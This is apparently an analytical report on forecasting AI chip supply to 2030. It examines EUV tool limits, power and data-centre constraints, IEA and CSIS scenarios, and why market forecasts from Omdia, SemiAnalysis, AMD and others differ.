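The 200 GW ceiling covers new chips made in a year, not the total in use. Chiam and colleagues' wafer figures imply about 350,000 Rubin GPUs for each 55,000 wafers, so the ceiling corresponds to roughly 70 million accelerators in 2030. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by then, which would use about a quarter of that year's maximum output.

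The 3.5 EUV tools needed to make the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, compared with around $50 billion for the data centre and its chips. Patel argues that money can't quickly buy more tools because their parts are so hard to make. Each tool contains about 18 mirrors and lenses, mostly from the German company Zeiss, where probably fewer than a thousand specialists work on them. The wider supply chain includes over 10,000 companies, many of which are wary of expanding after earlier slumps.

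### Testing the ceiling

The table changes one of Patel's assumptions at a time. The rows on ASML's output start from 275 existing tools, the middle of his range.

| Change | Ceiling in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 200 GW a year |
| Tools expose 100 wafers an hour | 267 GW |
| The 100 tools made in 2030 arrive too late to help | 171 GW |
| ASML makes 110 tools a year from 2028 | about 215 GW |
| ASML raises output by 30% every year to 2030 | about 245 GW |
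| AI gets half of all passes | 100 GW |
| AI gets 30% of all passes | 60 GW |

The tool speed used in the calculation is probably too low. Patel deliberately ignored improvements in speed, although he noted that ASML plans to double the power of its light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. ASML's newer tools are already more than twice as fast as its first ones, and owners can upgrade some old tools. But future chips may need more passes per wafer, which would offset part of the gain. Memory could need far fewer passes per bit around 2030 if makers succeed in building DRAM in many vertical layers.

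ASML now plans to expand faster than Patel assumed. He thought even a very aggressive expansion would raise output to only a little over 100 tools a year by the end of the decade. In July 2026, ASML planned to increase capacity for its standard EUV model by 30% in 2027, from about 65 tools in 2026, and was looking into another 30% for 2028 (ASML, 2026). Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* puts this at 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML could pass 100 two years earlier than Patel expected. By October, the company no longer thought this would meet demand in either year and was considering a larger increase for 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

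Part of the increase comes from faster assembly. The Next Web reported that ASML is cutting the time each tool spends in its cleanrooms from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16. ASML could then build about 40% more tools in the same space, if suppliers such as Zeiss keep up. It has also started building a second large campus in Eindhoven.

Even so, faster expansion raises the ceiling for 2030 only moderately, because ASML has already built or planned most of the tools that will be in use that year. If output grew by 30% every year, ASML would make about 185 tools in 2030, nearly twice Patel's figure, but the number in use would be less than a quarter higher. The new tools also have to reach the right fabs. Lapedus, in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, cites an estimate by the investment bank TD Cowen that TSMC would get 38 of the 88 tools ASML might make in 2027, although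 TSMC could use about 45.

The estimate depends most on the share of passes that goes to AI. According to Haubert, Enverus put that share at 20% to 25% in 2025 and expected about 30% by 2030, reasoning that most existing capacity is already committed to phone, PC and other customers. 30% of Patel's ceiling would be 60 GW a year.

Enverus's own forecast for 2030 is 25 GW of AI chips, with a range of 18 to 35 GW. This is far below 60 GW, probably because it counts only the chips' power. Enverus's figure for 2023 is 1.2 GW, close to the 1.4 GW that the 2 million H100-equivalents estimated in AI 2027 would draw at 700 watts each. If facilities need twice as much power as their chips, 25 GW of chips would need about 50 GW of data centres, fairly close to 60 GW.

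A 30% share may still be too low. AI companies can pay more for wafers than phone makers can, and Chiam and colleagues already expect AI to take most of the 3-nanometre output. But some phone chips are moving to the newer 2-nanometre process, which also needs EUV tools, so AI's share of all passes will rise more slowly than its share of 3-nanometre wafers.

Recent output gives some support to the figure of 3.5 tools per gigawatt. At that rate, 275 tools could supply 79 GW a year, and AI's 20% to 25% share would be 16 to 20 GW. Sales had been growing about 2.5-fold a year and were 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, which implies about 13 million for the whole year. At 1.1 kilowatts each, these would need about 14 GW of facility power. The match is only approximate because most of those chips used the older 5-nanometre process.

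The other stages would have to expand greatly before EUV tools became the only limit. Two hundred gigawatts of Rubin chips would take 11 million 3-nanometre wafers a year, nearly eight times the world's output in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. Even 60 GW would take 3.3 million, more than twice the 2025 output. Patel expects a lack of fab space to limit production in 2026 and 2027, and EUV tools to become the main constraint in 2028 or 2029.

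Chip makers could also avoid EUV by going back to the 7-nanometre process, which works with older lithography tools. Patel thinks this could happen if AI companies became desperate for computing power, but that the chips would perform worse than expected from their peak speeds. A model runs across many chips at once, and spreading it over more, weaker chips increases the time spent moving data between them. China is the most likely place to try this on a large scale. Patel expects the country to have its own working EUV tools by 2030, but not to produce many.

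The ceiling can also be used to check forecasts that extrapolate past growth. If the facility power needed per H100-equivalent falls from its 2025 level at the rate seen in leading supercomputers, it will be about 0.25 kilowatts in 2030, and 200 GW would power around 800 million H100-equivalents. Sales growth of 2.5-fold a year would require about 1.3 billion. Even if every EUV tool made AI chips, that growth could continue to 2030 only if tools or chips improved faster than assumed here.

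### From yearly output to a stock

The Europe 2031 *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about Europe's position in AI, checks the total stock against the EUV ceiling. It starts with about 30 GW of AI data centres at the beginning of 2026 and projects that annual growth will slow from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of the limit on EUV tools. The stock reaches about 370 GW in 2031. The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, had earlier projected 435 GW by 2030.

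To compare this with Patel's annual ceiling, the forecaster has to add up the years. If the number of EUV tools rises steadily from 275 at the start of 2026 to 700 at the end of 2031, the average over those six years is about 490. Then

490 tools × 6 years ÷ 3.5 tools per gigawatt = 840 GW

Europe 2031 itself gives a range of 780 to 870 GW. It assumes that half of this capacity could go to AI, which gives 390 to 430 GW, and concludes that its forecast of 370 GW is physically possible.

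The comparison slightly overstates what the fabs must produce, because 30 GW of the 370 GW already existed. Making the remaining 340 GW would take about 40% of all EUV capacity over the period, well above the 30% that Enverus expects for 2030. At 30%, the tools could add about 250 GW, bringing the stock to only 280 GW. Replacing retired chips would also use some of that capacity.

The check also covers only one input, EUV tools. The number of tools would not rule out 370 GW, but HBM or packaging still could, as Europe 2031 acknowledges. The forecast reaches 370 GW by assuming a slowdown in growth rather than calculating it from the number of tools.

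### Counting each chip from both ends

Factories may not use all their capacity, so SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model* counts each type of chip in two ways. The supply count uses orders for logic wafers, bookings at packaging plants and memory makers' production plans to estimate how many chips could be made. The demand count separately tracks the chips shipped each quarter. SemiAnalysis then reconciles the two. The model covers more than 85 chips and 60 buyers, with forecasts to 2030.

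Suppose next year's wafer orders would cover 6 million units of an accelerator, the packaging bookings 5 million and the planned memory 4.5 million. The supply count is 4.5 million, the smallest of the three. If shipments also come to 4.5 million, memory is probably the limit, and extra wafers would not increase shipments. If shipments are only 4 million, the analyst has to find out what happened to the other half million units. They may be held until a data centre opens, or the maker may have no buyer for them.

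A forecast based only on wafers and packaging would count unsold chips as sales, and there can be many of them. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which it probably meant to sell in China once it had permission, according to Epoch AI.

The two counts are also less independent than they look, because suppliers plan their capacity around customers' expectations. In October 2026, Xinhua reported that ASML's chief executive attributed the rise in orders mainly to customers' expectations about the size and duration of AI investment. A month later, SemiAnalysis cut its spending forecast because AI revenue was growing more slowly. If buyers cancel or delay orders for the same reason, the new fabs and tools will still arrive, but factory capacity will no longer determine how many accelerators are sold.

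## Electricity and building sites as limits

Accelerators need buildings, cooling and electricity to operate, as well as factories to make them. Forecasters can treat electricity as a limit on the number of chips in use, a cause of delayed purchases or a cost.

### Ceiling, delay and cost

Forecasters calculate the maximum number of accelerators by dividing the available power by the facility power each chip needs. Thirty gigawatts of new data centres can run 15 million accelerators at 2 kW each, or 10 million if the next generation needs 3 kW. Measured in computing capacity, the same 30 GW supports 27 million H100-equivalents at the 2025 rate of 1.1 kW each, or 120 million if the rate falls to 0.25 kW by 2030.

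The limit on electricity caps the number of chips a company can run at once, so a company with no spare power can still buy accelerators to replace old ones. For example, retiring a million H100s frees 1.4 GW, enough to run 700,000 new chips at 2 kW each. If each new chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, computing capacity rises by 75% with no increase in electricity use.

A delay moves purchases from one year to the next. Suppose companies plan to open 10 GW of data centres every year from 2028, enough for 5 million accelerators, but 4 GW always opens a year late. They can install only 3 million accelerators in 2028, but they install the full 5 million in 2029 because the late sites from 2028 make up for those that slip to 2030. A constant delay therefore lowers sales once, and sales keep falling short only if delays get longer.

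The price of electricity matters much less. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs around $50 billion, including its chips. If accelerators make up half of that cost and the site runs at full power all year, the main yearly costs are as follows.

1. Accelerators: $25 billion over five years = $5 billion.
2. Other equipment and buildings: $25 billion over ten years = $2.5 billion.
3. Electricity: 8.76 TWh at $100 per megawatt-hour = $0.88 billion.
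4. Electricity's share: $0.88 billion ÷ $8.38 billion = about 10%.

Including interest and staff costs would make electricity's share smaller still. The electricity price is in line with estimates from the International Energy Agency, whose *Energy and AI* puts the cost of supplying a data centre mostly from wind, solar and batteries at about $100 per megawatt-hour in Europe and $70 in China. At $70, electricity's share falls to 8%.

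Doubling the price of electricity to $200 would raise the total cost by only about 10%, while leaving equipment idle for six weeks costs as much as a year's electricity. AI companies therefore have good reason to pay well above the usual price for power they can get sooner.

### The IEA's method

The IEA forecasts the electricity use of all data centres, including those that do no AI work. Its *Energy demand from AI* explains that the key input is the number of servers the industry expects to ship.

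1. Take expected shipments of each type of server, mainly from the market research firms IDC and Omdia.
2. Add up shipments over the years and remove servers that have reached the end of their lives, which gives the stock.
3. Estimate each server's average power: (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power.
4. Add storage and networking equipment, then multiply by the overhead for cooling and power supply.

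Utilisation in step 3 is the share of a server's computing resources in active use. It can be much higher than the share of a chip's peak arithmetic capacity used for useful work, because a chip waiting for data still counts as busy. The overhead in step 4 is called power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. The best large data centres have a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, while older ones have 1.5 to 1.7.

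Suppose makers ship a million AI servers, each with eight accelerators, a maximum draw of 10 kW and an idle draw of 2 kW. At 60% utilisation, each server averages

(10 − 2) × 0.6 + 2 = 6.8 kW

With a PUE of 1.2, the facility needs 8.2 kW per server, and the million servers use about 71 TWh a year. At 80% utilisation they would use 88 TWh. The IEA uses American estimates of utilisation rates, idle power and server lifetimes for the whole world, so its results for other countries are less certain.

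Converting a chip's rated power into facility power takes more than PUE, which covers cooling and power supply but leaves out the processors, memory and fans that share the server with the accelerators. For a 1,000 W accelerator, a PUE of 1.2 gives 1,200 W, but the facility needs 2,000 W per accelerator in total.

### The four cases

In the Base Case of the IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres' electricity use roughly doubles from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. AI-focused data centres use about 465 TWh in 2030, about three times as much as in 2025. Annual shipments of accelerators grow 2.2-fold over the same five years.

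That growth in shipments works out at 17% a year. At that rate, annual sales would rise from roughly 11 million accelerators in 2025 to 24 million in 2030, close to the 27 million from extending one recent year's growth in chip numbers.

The other cases change the assumptions about AI adoption, efficiency and bottlenecks. The table gives the updated figures beside those for 2035 from the IEA's 2025 report.

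| Case | Main assumption | 2030 | 2035 | 2035, as forecast in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | current trends, with bottlenecks in chips and power | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh | about 1,200 TWh |
| Lift-Off | faster AI adoption, and bottlenecks ease | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh | over 1,700 TWh |
| High Efficiency | same demand for services, less electricity per task | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh | about 970 TWh |
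| Headwinds | slower adoption, weaker investment and local delays | 833 TWh | 942 TWh | about 700 TWh |

The IEA's highest case is only 21% above its lowest in 2030, but 74% above it in 2035. The IEA calls its 2035 figures exploratory. The text of its update still gives a range of 700 to 1,700 TWh for that year, while the data tables give 942 to 1,637 TWh.

The IEA's main change for 2030 was to lower the Lift-Off Case. The 2025 version had electricity use tripling from its 2024 level by 2030, to roughly 1,250 TWh, about a quarter more than the updated figure. *The IEA Weighs in*, a commentary by a reviewer of the 2025 report, attributes the cut to physical limits on building data centres, which the IEA expects to ease later. The narrow range for 2030 therefore depends on those limits holding in all of the IEA's cases.

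To turn these figures into chips, a forecaster also needs to know how much of its full power the equipment draws on average. In the Base Case, the world's data centres use 945 TWh in 2030, an average draw of 108 GW, or 48% of their 226 GW capacity. AI-focused centres use 465 TWh, an average of 53 GW. At 2 kW per chip, that would run 27 million accelerators at full power or 55 million at 48% of it. AI centres probably run closer to full power than ordinary ones, which makes the lower figure more likely. Any rise in power per chip would also reduce the number.

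### Why electricity forecasts cannot confirm chip forecasts

The IEA's electricity total is itself largely a forecast of chip sales, so converting another chip forecast into electricity and getting a similar total is weak evidence that the forecast is right. If Omdia expects makers to ship 20 million accelerators and the IEA assumes 2 kW for each, the total is 40 GW. Dividing 40 GW by 2 kW gives Omdia's 20 million again, whether or not Omdia was right.

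The IEA compares its shipment data with figures from SemiAnalysis and other sources, so its electricity forecast is not fully independent of SemiAnalysis's chip forecasts.

The IEA reports that data centres' electricity use grew 17% in 2025, in line with its projections. This match is a weaker test of the projections than it seems, because the 2025 total is an estimate made before the largest cloud companies had published their electricity use for that year. Metered consumption would be a better check, as would counts of data centres under construction. The IEA tracks construction projects but still bases its model on shipments.

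### The CSIS model

CSIS's *The AI Power Surge*, published in early 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, tests finance, hardware and power together. It covers only generative AI in the United States. Each of its three scenarios assumes that the investment boom that began in 2023 lasts for a different length of time:

- Second Industrial Revolution: eight years or more, because AI transforms the whole economy
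- PC Explosion: five years, because AI transforms some industries but changes others only modestly
- Dot-Com Boom: two years, so the surge would already have been ending in 2025

CSIS's model starts with capital spending, which it projects from census data for 2014 to 2024. It converts that spending into H100-equivalents, assuming their price falls 48% a year, and then into power, assuming each needs 1,400 W in 2024 and 249 W in 2030. It also assumes that equipment wears out over five years. CSIS draws its main conclusions from the scenario with the longest boom, which puts the most strain on all three inputs.

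| Longest boom | Result by 2030 | CSIS's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | $2.35 trillion of total spending; interest and depreciation reach $430 billion a year | manageable |
| Hardware | about 159 million H100-equivalents a year, or 15% to 50% of TSMC's capacity | feasible |
| Power | 84 GW for generative AI, up from 4 GW in 2024 | the hardest limit |

CSIS compares the $430 billion with the $7.3 trillion that all American businesses would spend on interest and depreciation in 2030 if past growth continued. The 84 GW of power is about equal to the highest demand ever recorded on the main Texas grid, and close to the 100 GW that the IEA projects in its Base Case for all American data centres in 2030, including those that do no AI work.

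CSIS's spending and power results are hard to reconcile with today's costs. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $2.35 trillion would build 47 GW, and 84 GW would cost $4.2 trillion. CSIS gets more power per dollar partly because its 48% annual fall in price reflects better algorithms as well as cheaper chips. An algorithm that needs less arithmetic makes AI cheaper, but it doesn't let a company buy more hardware with the same budget. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that, without algorithmic gains, the cost of computing halves every two and a half years, or falls about 24% a year. With a slower fall in price, finance would be a tighter limit than CSIS found, and power a looser one.

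### Why requests for grid connections overstate demand

Before a data centre can draw power from the grid, its developer must apply for a connection. The total power requested in these applications is far too high to be a good measure of future demand. Requests from large users in Texas rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 410 GW in April 2026, nearly five times the grid's record demand. Data centres accounted for over 87% of the 410 GW. At 2 kW per chip, their share could power about 180 million accelerators, nine times as many as the five largest designers had shipped by the end of 2025.

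Many applications for grid connections are speculative. A landowner or new developer can apply without a customer, finance or equipment, hoping to sell the site once it has a connection. Large companies also secure land in several places and build only where they can get power and permits soonest. Developers who go ahead often ask for more power than they need at first, because they fill a data centre with servers gradually.

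Suppose a cloud company needs one 1 GW data centre and applies for a grid connection at three sites. Two developers each apply for 1 GW as well, hoping to win the company as a tenant. The queue now contains 5 GW of requests for 1 GW of demand. Four of the five applications will fail or lapse even if the company builds exactly what it planned.

SemiAnalysis's *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) classed 311 GW of the Texas requests as "phantom" demand. Speculative applications slowed after Texas began requiring applicants to prove they controlled the site and to pay a study fee of at least $100,000. That fee is tiny compared with the cost of a data centre, so it mostly deters applicants who have little intention of building.

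Britain and the Canadian province of Alberta face the same problem as Texas. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. In Alberta, requests for 16 GW also exceeded the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily limited new connections to 1.2 GW.

### What happened to real sites in 2026

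In April 2026, news outlets began reporting that half of the American data centre capacity due that year faced delay or cancellation. They based the claim on data from the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW to open in 2026 but found only 5 GW under construction.

Knuhtsen and colleagues checked the claim against satellite images and local filings. They found that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Many of the supposedly delayed projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. One developer had announced that 300 MW of a 5 GW campus would open that year, but satellite images showed no sign of work.

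Over the previous six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for end-of-2026 capacity by about 1% for sites that large cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites they rent. SemiAnalysis sells this tracking data, so it has an interest in showing rival estimates are wrong. Its forecast could also have stayed steady even if sites opened later than their owners had promised, because it already allowed for many delays.

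In New Jersey, a developer planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a data centre for the cloud company Nebius in four months, but it took ten or eleven. Suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took much longer than putting up the building.

A campus for Oracle in New Mexico was going to generate its own power with gas turbines, but state regulators found that their emissions could exceed the limits in the permit applications. In April 2026, Oracle switched to fuel cells, which emit less but still need gas from a new pipeline. The state had already refused to let that pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029.

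The small change in total capacity matters more to a forecast of world chip sales than the worst individual cases do. But a two-year delay at a gigawatt site would postpone the installation of about 500,000 accelerators, unless the buyer found room for them elsewhere.

### Whether power or chips are the tighter limit

Patel argues that the United States can find enough power and that a shortage of chipmaking tools will be the main limit by 2030. Patel expects the power to come from many kinds of generators from many suppliers. If gas turbines are scarce, for example, a developer can use engines or fuel cells. Leading-edge chip production has no comparable range of substitutes, since nearly all of it depends on TSMC's factories and ASML's EUV tools. Electricity is also a small share of costs, so AI companies can afford generators that would be too expensive for most other users.

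Others expect power and construction to be the harder problem. Alex Cordovil of the market research firm Dell'Oro said in July 2026, "Demand is no longer the open question—delivery is." IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* quotes Cordovil's list of constraints: equipment lead times, construction labour, grid connections and the consent of local communities. By then the first statewide ban on new data centres had taken effect, months after Maine's governor vetoed a similar one.

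Mario Morales, AMD's head of corporate strategy, gave a more extreme version of this view. He suggested that electricity might be the ultimate constraint and that AI would need about 700 GW by 2030, more than twice today's global power capacity (Chen, 2026, *Semicon China 2026*). That comparison can't be right, since peak demand in the United States alone was 745 GW in 2024. The 700 GW is also three times the capacity of all data centres in the IEA's Base Case for 2030.

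Long waits for equipment and connections are better evidence that power could hold back growth. In many places a grid connection takes five to ten years. Gas turbines take about five years to arrive, and transformers two to three. A company that joined such a grid queue or ordered a turbine in late 2026 would wait until after 2030. Most of the power for 2030 has to come from projects already in the queue or from equipment that developers can install faster.

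Generating power on site avoids the grid queue, but the IEA doubts it can replace the grid on a large scale. A data centre without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden changes in load, so developers have to build 30% to 70% more capacity than the site uses. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power at data centres by 2030. If that range includes the spares, the generators could meet only about 9 to 21 GW of demand. The Base Case adds 112 GW of data centre capacity between 2025 and 2030, so the grid would still have to supply most of it.

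Developers have proposed much more, about 70 GW, but only 5.6 GW was under construction when the IEA published its update, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. On-site power could grow faster than the IEA expects if AI companies pay enough to expand production of engines and fuel cells. The New Mexico project shows that the companies would still need permits and a supply of fuel.

The evidence for a chip shortage is stronger in the near term. The IEA cites analysts' estimates that memory makers can supply enough high-bandwidth memory for at most 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while inventories fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Buyers would have less reason to pay such high prices for memory if a lack of powered buildings were the main limit. These market conditions and the small changes in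 SemiAnalysis's capacity forecast suggest that chips limited world output more than power did in 2026, and will probably do so again in 2027.

Power can still be the tighter limit in some places. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the projected demand of six large technology companies' data centres with each region's generating capacity. By 2030, projected demand is nearly half of capacity in Ireland and more than a quarter in Oregon, but less than a tenth in Texas and Japan. The study assumes its growth rates instead of estimating them, so it is better evidence of where shortages could occur than of how severe they will be. Its results suggest that companies could avoid some local shortages by building elsewhere.

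The evidence does not clearly show whether chips or power will be the tighter limit from 2028 to 2030. New factories will begin to ease the memory shortage, but too few EUV tools may cause another chip shortage. SemiAnalysis expected American politics to delay 5.8 GW of data centres due in 2027 and 2028. Money may also run short before chips or power do. If the weak AI revenue and tight credit behind SemiAnalysis's later cuts persist, companies could have more chips and power than they need.

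## Why forecasts for 2030 differ

Forecasts of world spending on AI chips in 2030 run from $286 billion to about $1.5 trillion. The lowest comes from Omdia, a market research firm whose shipment data the IEA uses. *AI Chips for Data Centers and Cloud 2025-2035*, by the research firm IDTechEx, forecasts $453 billion. Forecasts of power and electricity are just as far apart.

The table shows growth from 2025 unless it gives another starting year. For the AI Futures Project, it shows growth from 30 GW, the Europe 2031 forecast's estimate for the start of 2026.

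| Group | Date | What the figure counts | Unit | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | August 2025 | AI chips for data centres, including ordinary processors with AI circuits | sales in the year | $286 billion | 7% |
| IDTechEx | 2025 | much the same chips as Omdia | sales in the year | $453 billion | 14% |
| S&P Global | May 2026 | all AI hardware | sales in the year | $946 billion | 26% |
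| AMD | July 2026 | data centre accelerators | sales in the year | $1.4 trillion | over 45% |
| SemiAnalysis | 2 November 2026 | accelerators | sales in the year | about $1.5 trillion | 40% from 2026 |
| SemiAnalysis | 13 November 2026 | accelerators | sales in the year | $923 billion | 24% from 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | AI data centres in use | power capacity | 435 GW | 71% |
| AI Futures Project | 2026 | AI data centres in use | power capacity | 300 GW | 58% |
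| IEA Base Case | 2026 | all data centres | electricity in the year | 950 TWh | 14% |
| IEA Base Case | 2026 | AI-focused data centres | electricity in the year | 465 TWh | 25% |

The 300 GW figure comes from an early version of Europe 2031, which attributes it to a forecast that the AI Futures Project was about to publish. Europe 2031 extended it by one year to get 373 GW in 2031.

Most of the spread among dollar forecasts comes from how much growth they assume and when they were made. Differences in what forecasters count matter most when comparing forecasts in dollars with those in gigawatts or terawatt-hours. Commercial interests and beliefs about AI progress explain less.

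### Similar starting points, different growth

Omdia, IDTechEx and AMD all start from a market of similar size. Omdia expected sales of $207 billion in 2025, IDTechEx's growth rate implies about $235 billion, and AMD's chart begins at about $200 billion. The forecasts move apart because five years of growth multiply those sales by very different amounts:

- Omdia, at 6.7% a year: 1.067⁵ = 1.4
- IDTechEx, at 14%: 1.14⁵ = 1.9
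- SemiAnalysis, at 33%: 1.33⁵ = 4.2
- AMD, at 45%: 1.45⁵ = 6.4

The SemiAnalysis rate is based on assumed 2025 sales of about $220 billion, midway between Omdia's figure and IDTechEx's. If AMD applied Omdia's growth rate to its own starting point, it would forecast about $280 billion for 2030, almost the same as Omdia's forecast.

Omdia expected the market's growth to keep slowing. It estimated that the market grew by more than 250% a year between 2022 and 2024, and forecast growth of 67% in 2025. It thought AI's share of data centre spending would peak in 2026 and then taper off. Omdia saw some reasons for growth, such as reasoning models, which generate many tokens that never appear in the final answer. But it thought that smaller, specialised models and more efficient training and inference were slowing demand for computing.

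AMD emphasises growing use. In *The Money AMD Is Chasing With Its Rackscale AI System Roadmaps*, Morgan (2026) reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, sees no sign that the fivefold annual growth in training is slowing, and expects the shift towards inference to drive demand even more.

The evidence so far favours AMD's view of efficiency. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but AI-focused data centres still used 50% more electricity in 2025. They would have done about 15 times as much work if the mix of tasks had stayed the same, but users also moved to heavier tasks such as video and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply. One year of rising use does not show that use will keep growing faster than efficiency until 2030, and Omdia's argument could still prove right later in the decade.

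Forecasters disagree about how much AI people use today. The research group Exponential View, the source of AMD's chart of token growth, estimated that the world used 35 quadrillion tokens in February 2026. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 40 quadrillion for a quarter, or about 13 quadrillion a month. Part of the gap may be due to timing, since use is growing so fast, but a forecaster who estimates demand from token use could start with a figure more than twice as high as another's.

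### The date of the forecast

Omdia's forecast for 2030 already looks out of date. SemiAnalysis expects accelerator sales of $392 billion in 2026, over a third more than Omdia forecast for 2030.

To separate the effect of the forecast's age from that of its growth rate, start each of the 2025 forecasts again from $392 billion in 2026 and keep its original growth rate:

- Omdia: $392 billion × 1.067⁴ = $508 billion in 2030, up from $286 billion
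- IDTechEx: $392 billion × 1.14⁴ = $662 billion, up from $453 billion

In both cases, the new starting point closes about half of the proportional gap with SemiAnalysis's $923 billion. The rest comes from slower assumed growth after 2026. Comparing Omdia's original figure with SemiAnalysis's therefore overstates how much the two firms disagree about the late 2020s.

Some newer forecasts are lower than the ones they replaced. The AI Futures Project lowered its estimate for 2030 by 31%, from 435 GW to 300 GW. SemiAnalysis cut its own by 40%, or about $600 billion, in 11 days. That reduction is larger than Omdia's entire forecast.

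Recent forecasts for 2027 are much closer together. *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough*, a review by the technology research firm Creative Strategies, puts accelerator sales in 2027 at $720 billion. SemiAnalysis forecast about $774 billion at the start of November, $627 billion after its first cut and $726 billion in December. The highest forecast is only 23% above the lowest.

The forecasts disagree mainly about 2028 to 2030. If sales reach $700 billion in 2027, they would need to grow 10% a year to reach SemiAnalysis's $923 billion in 2030, but 26% a year to reach AMD's $1.4 trillion. Orders and construction already under way are little help in judging which is more likely, because most of the chips for those years will go into data centres that companies have yet to finance.

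### What each forecast counts

S&P Global's 2030 forecast of $946 billion is close to SemiAnalysis's $923 billion, but it covers all AI hardware, not just chips. S&P Global puts AI hardware sales at $298 billion in 2025, and Omdia's and IDTechEx's figures for AI chips that year are 70% to 80% of that amount. If chips keep the same share, S&P Global's forecast includes roughly $660 billion to $750 billion of chips, and SemiAnalysis's forecast is 24% to 40% higher than that.

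Differing scope could also explain much of the gap between AMD's and SemiAnalysis's forecasts. AMD's $1.4 trillion may include whole systems, as S&P Global describes it. If it does, and servers cost 38% more than the GPUs inside them, as H100 servers did, AMD's forecast contains about $1 trillion of chips ($1.4 trillion ÷ 1.38), only 10% more than SemiAnalysis expects.

However, AMD's figure of $200 billion for 2025 suggests that it mostly counts chips. If that figure covered whole servers, the chips in them would be worth about $145 billion, far less than the $207 billion that Omdia expected for chips. Most of the gap between AMD's and SemiAnalysis's forecasts is therefore probably a real disagreement about growth.

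Differences in scope cannot explain why the forecasts from Omdia and IDTechEx are so low. Both forecasts include ordinary processors with built-in AI circuits, which most counts of accelerators leave out. Removing those processors would make the forecasts even lower.

### Converting dollars into gigawatts

The dollar forecasts cover purchases in a single year, while the AI Futures Project's forecast covers the total stock of accelerators. Comparing them requires the cost of the accelerators in each gigawatt of new capacity. A forecaster can estimate this cost from SemiAnalysis's November forecast for 2028, using the capacity figure that 金融界 reports.

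1. Accelerator cost per gigawatt: $758 billion ÷ 50.5 GW = $15 billion.
2. Capacity that 2030 spending buys: $923 billion ÷ $15 billion = 62 GW.
3. Capacity that a stock of 300 GW requires: (300 GW − 30 GW) ÷ 5 years = 54 GW a year on average.

On this calculation, a forecast of $923 billion and a forecast of 300 GW describe similar futures. SemiAnalysis's December figures for 2028 give almost the same cost, $15.5 billion per gigawatt. The 50.5 GW excludes China, so if the $758 billion includes Chinese purchases, the true cost per gigawatt is slightly lower.

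Sales in 2026 provide a rough check on the cost of $15 billion per GW. At that cost, $392 billion buys 26 GW. Epoch AI's growth rate implies sales of about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If the power each needs at the facility falls from its 2025 level by one year of typical efficiency gains, to 0.82 kW, they need 27 GW in total.

The average of 54 GW a year probably understates the capacity that must be added in 2030 to reach 300 GW, because additions grow over the period. Europe 2031's extension of the forecast adds 73 GW in 2031. If accelerators last five years, companies would also have to replace those bought in 2025, which use about 14 GW. Total purchases in 2030 would then need to be between 68 GW and 87 GW. For $923 billion to buy that much, the accelerator cost would have to fall to between $11 billion and $14 billion per gigawatt.

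The result depends heavily on the cost, as the table shows.

| Accelerator cost per gigawatt | Capacity bought with $923 billion | Where the cost comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | 37 GW | half the $50 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre today |
| $15 billion | 62 GW | SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2028 |
| $10 billion | 92 GW | the same forecast, with a further one-third fall in 2029 |

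The lowest cost follows from SemiAnalysis's expectation that spending per unit of silicon will fall by a third in 2029, assuming the power needed per unit of silicon stays the same. That assumption is uncertain, because SemiAnalysis has also changed its view of how much power future chips will draw. 456X Semi-AI reports that the November revision lowered expected power demand in 2030 by about a third, and that 60% of this reduction came from lower expected power per chip. The revision lowered expected power, spending and silicon area by different percentages, so the size of a disagreement between two forecasters can depend on the unit they use.

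At $15 billion per gigawatt, the $1.4 trillion that AMD forecasts would buy 93 GW in 2030. That fits better with the AI Futures Project's older forecast of 435 GW, which requires an average of 81 GW a year. The $286 billion that Omdia forecasts would buy 19 GW, less than companies are buying in 2026.

### Why the IEA's figure is so much lower

Converting the AI Futures Project's forecast into electricity reveals a much larger disagreement. If 300 GW of AI data centres run at 75% of capacity on average, they use

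300 GW × 0.75 × 8.76 = 1,970 TWh a year

That is twice the electricity the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030, and more than four times the 465 TWh it expects AI-focused ones to use. Even in the IEA's Lift-Off Case, all data centres use only 1,008 TWh.

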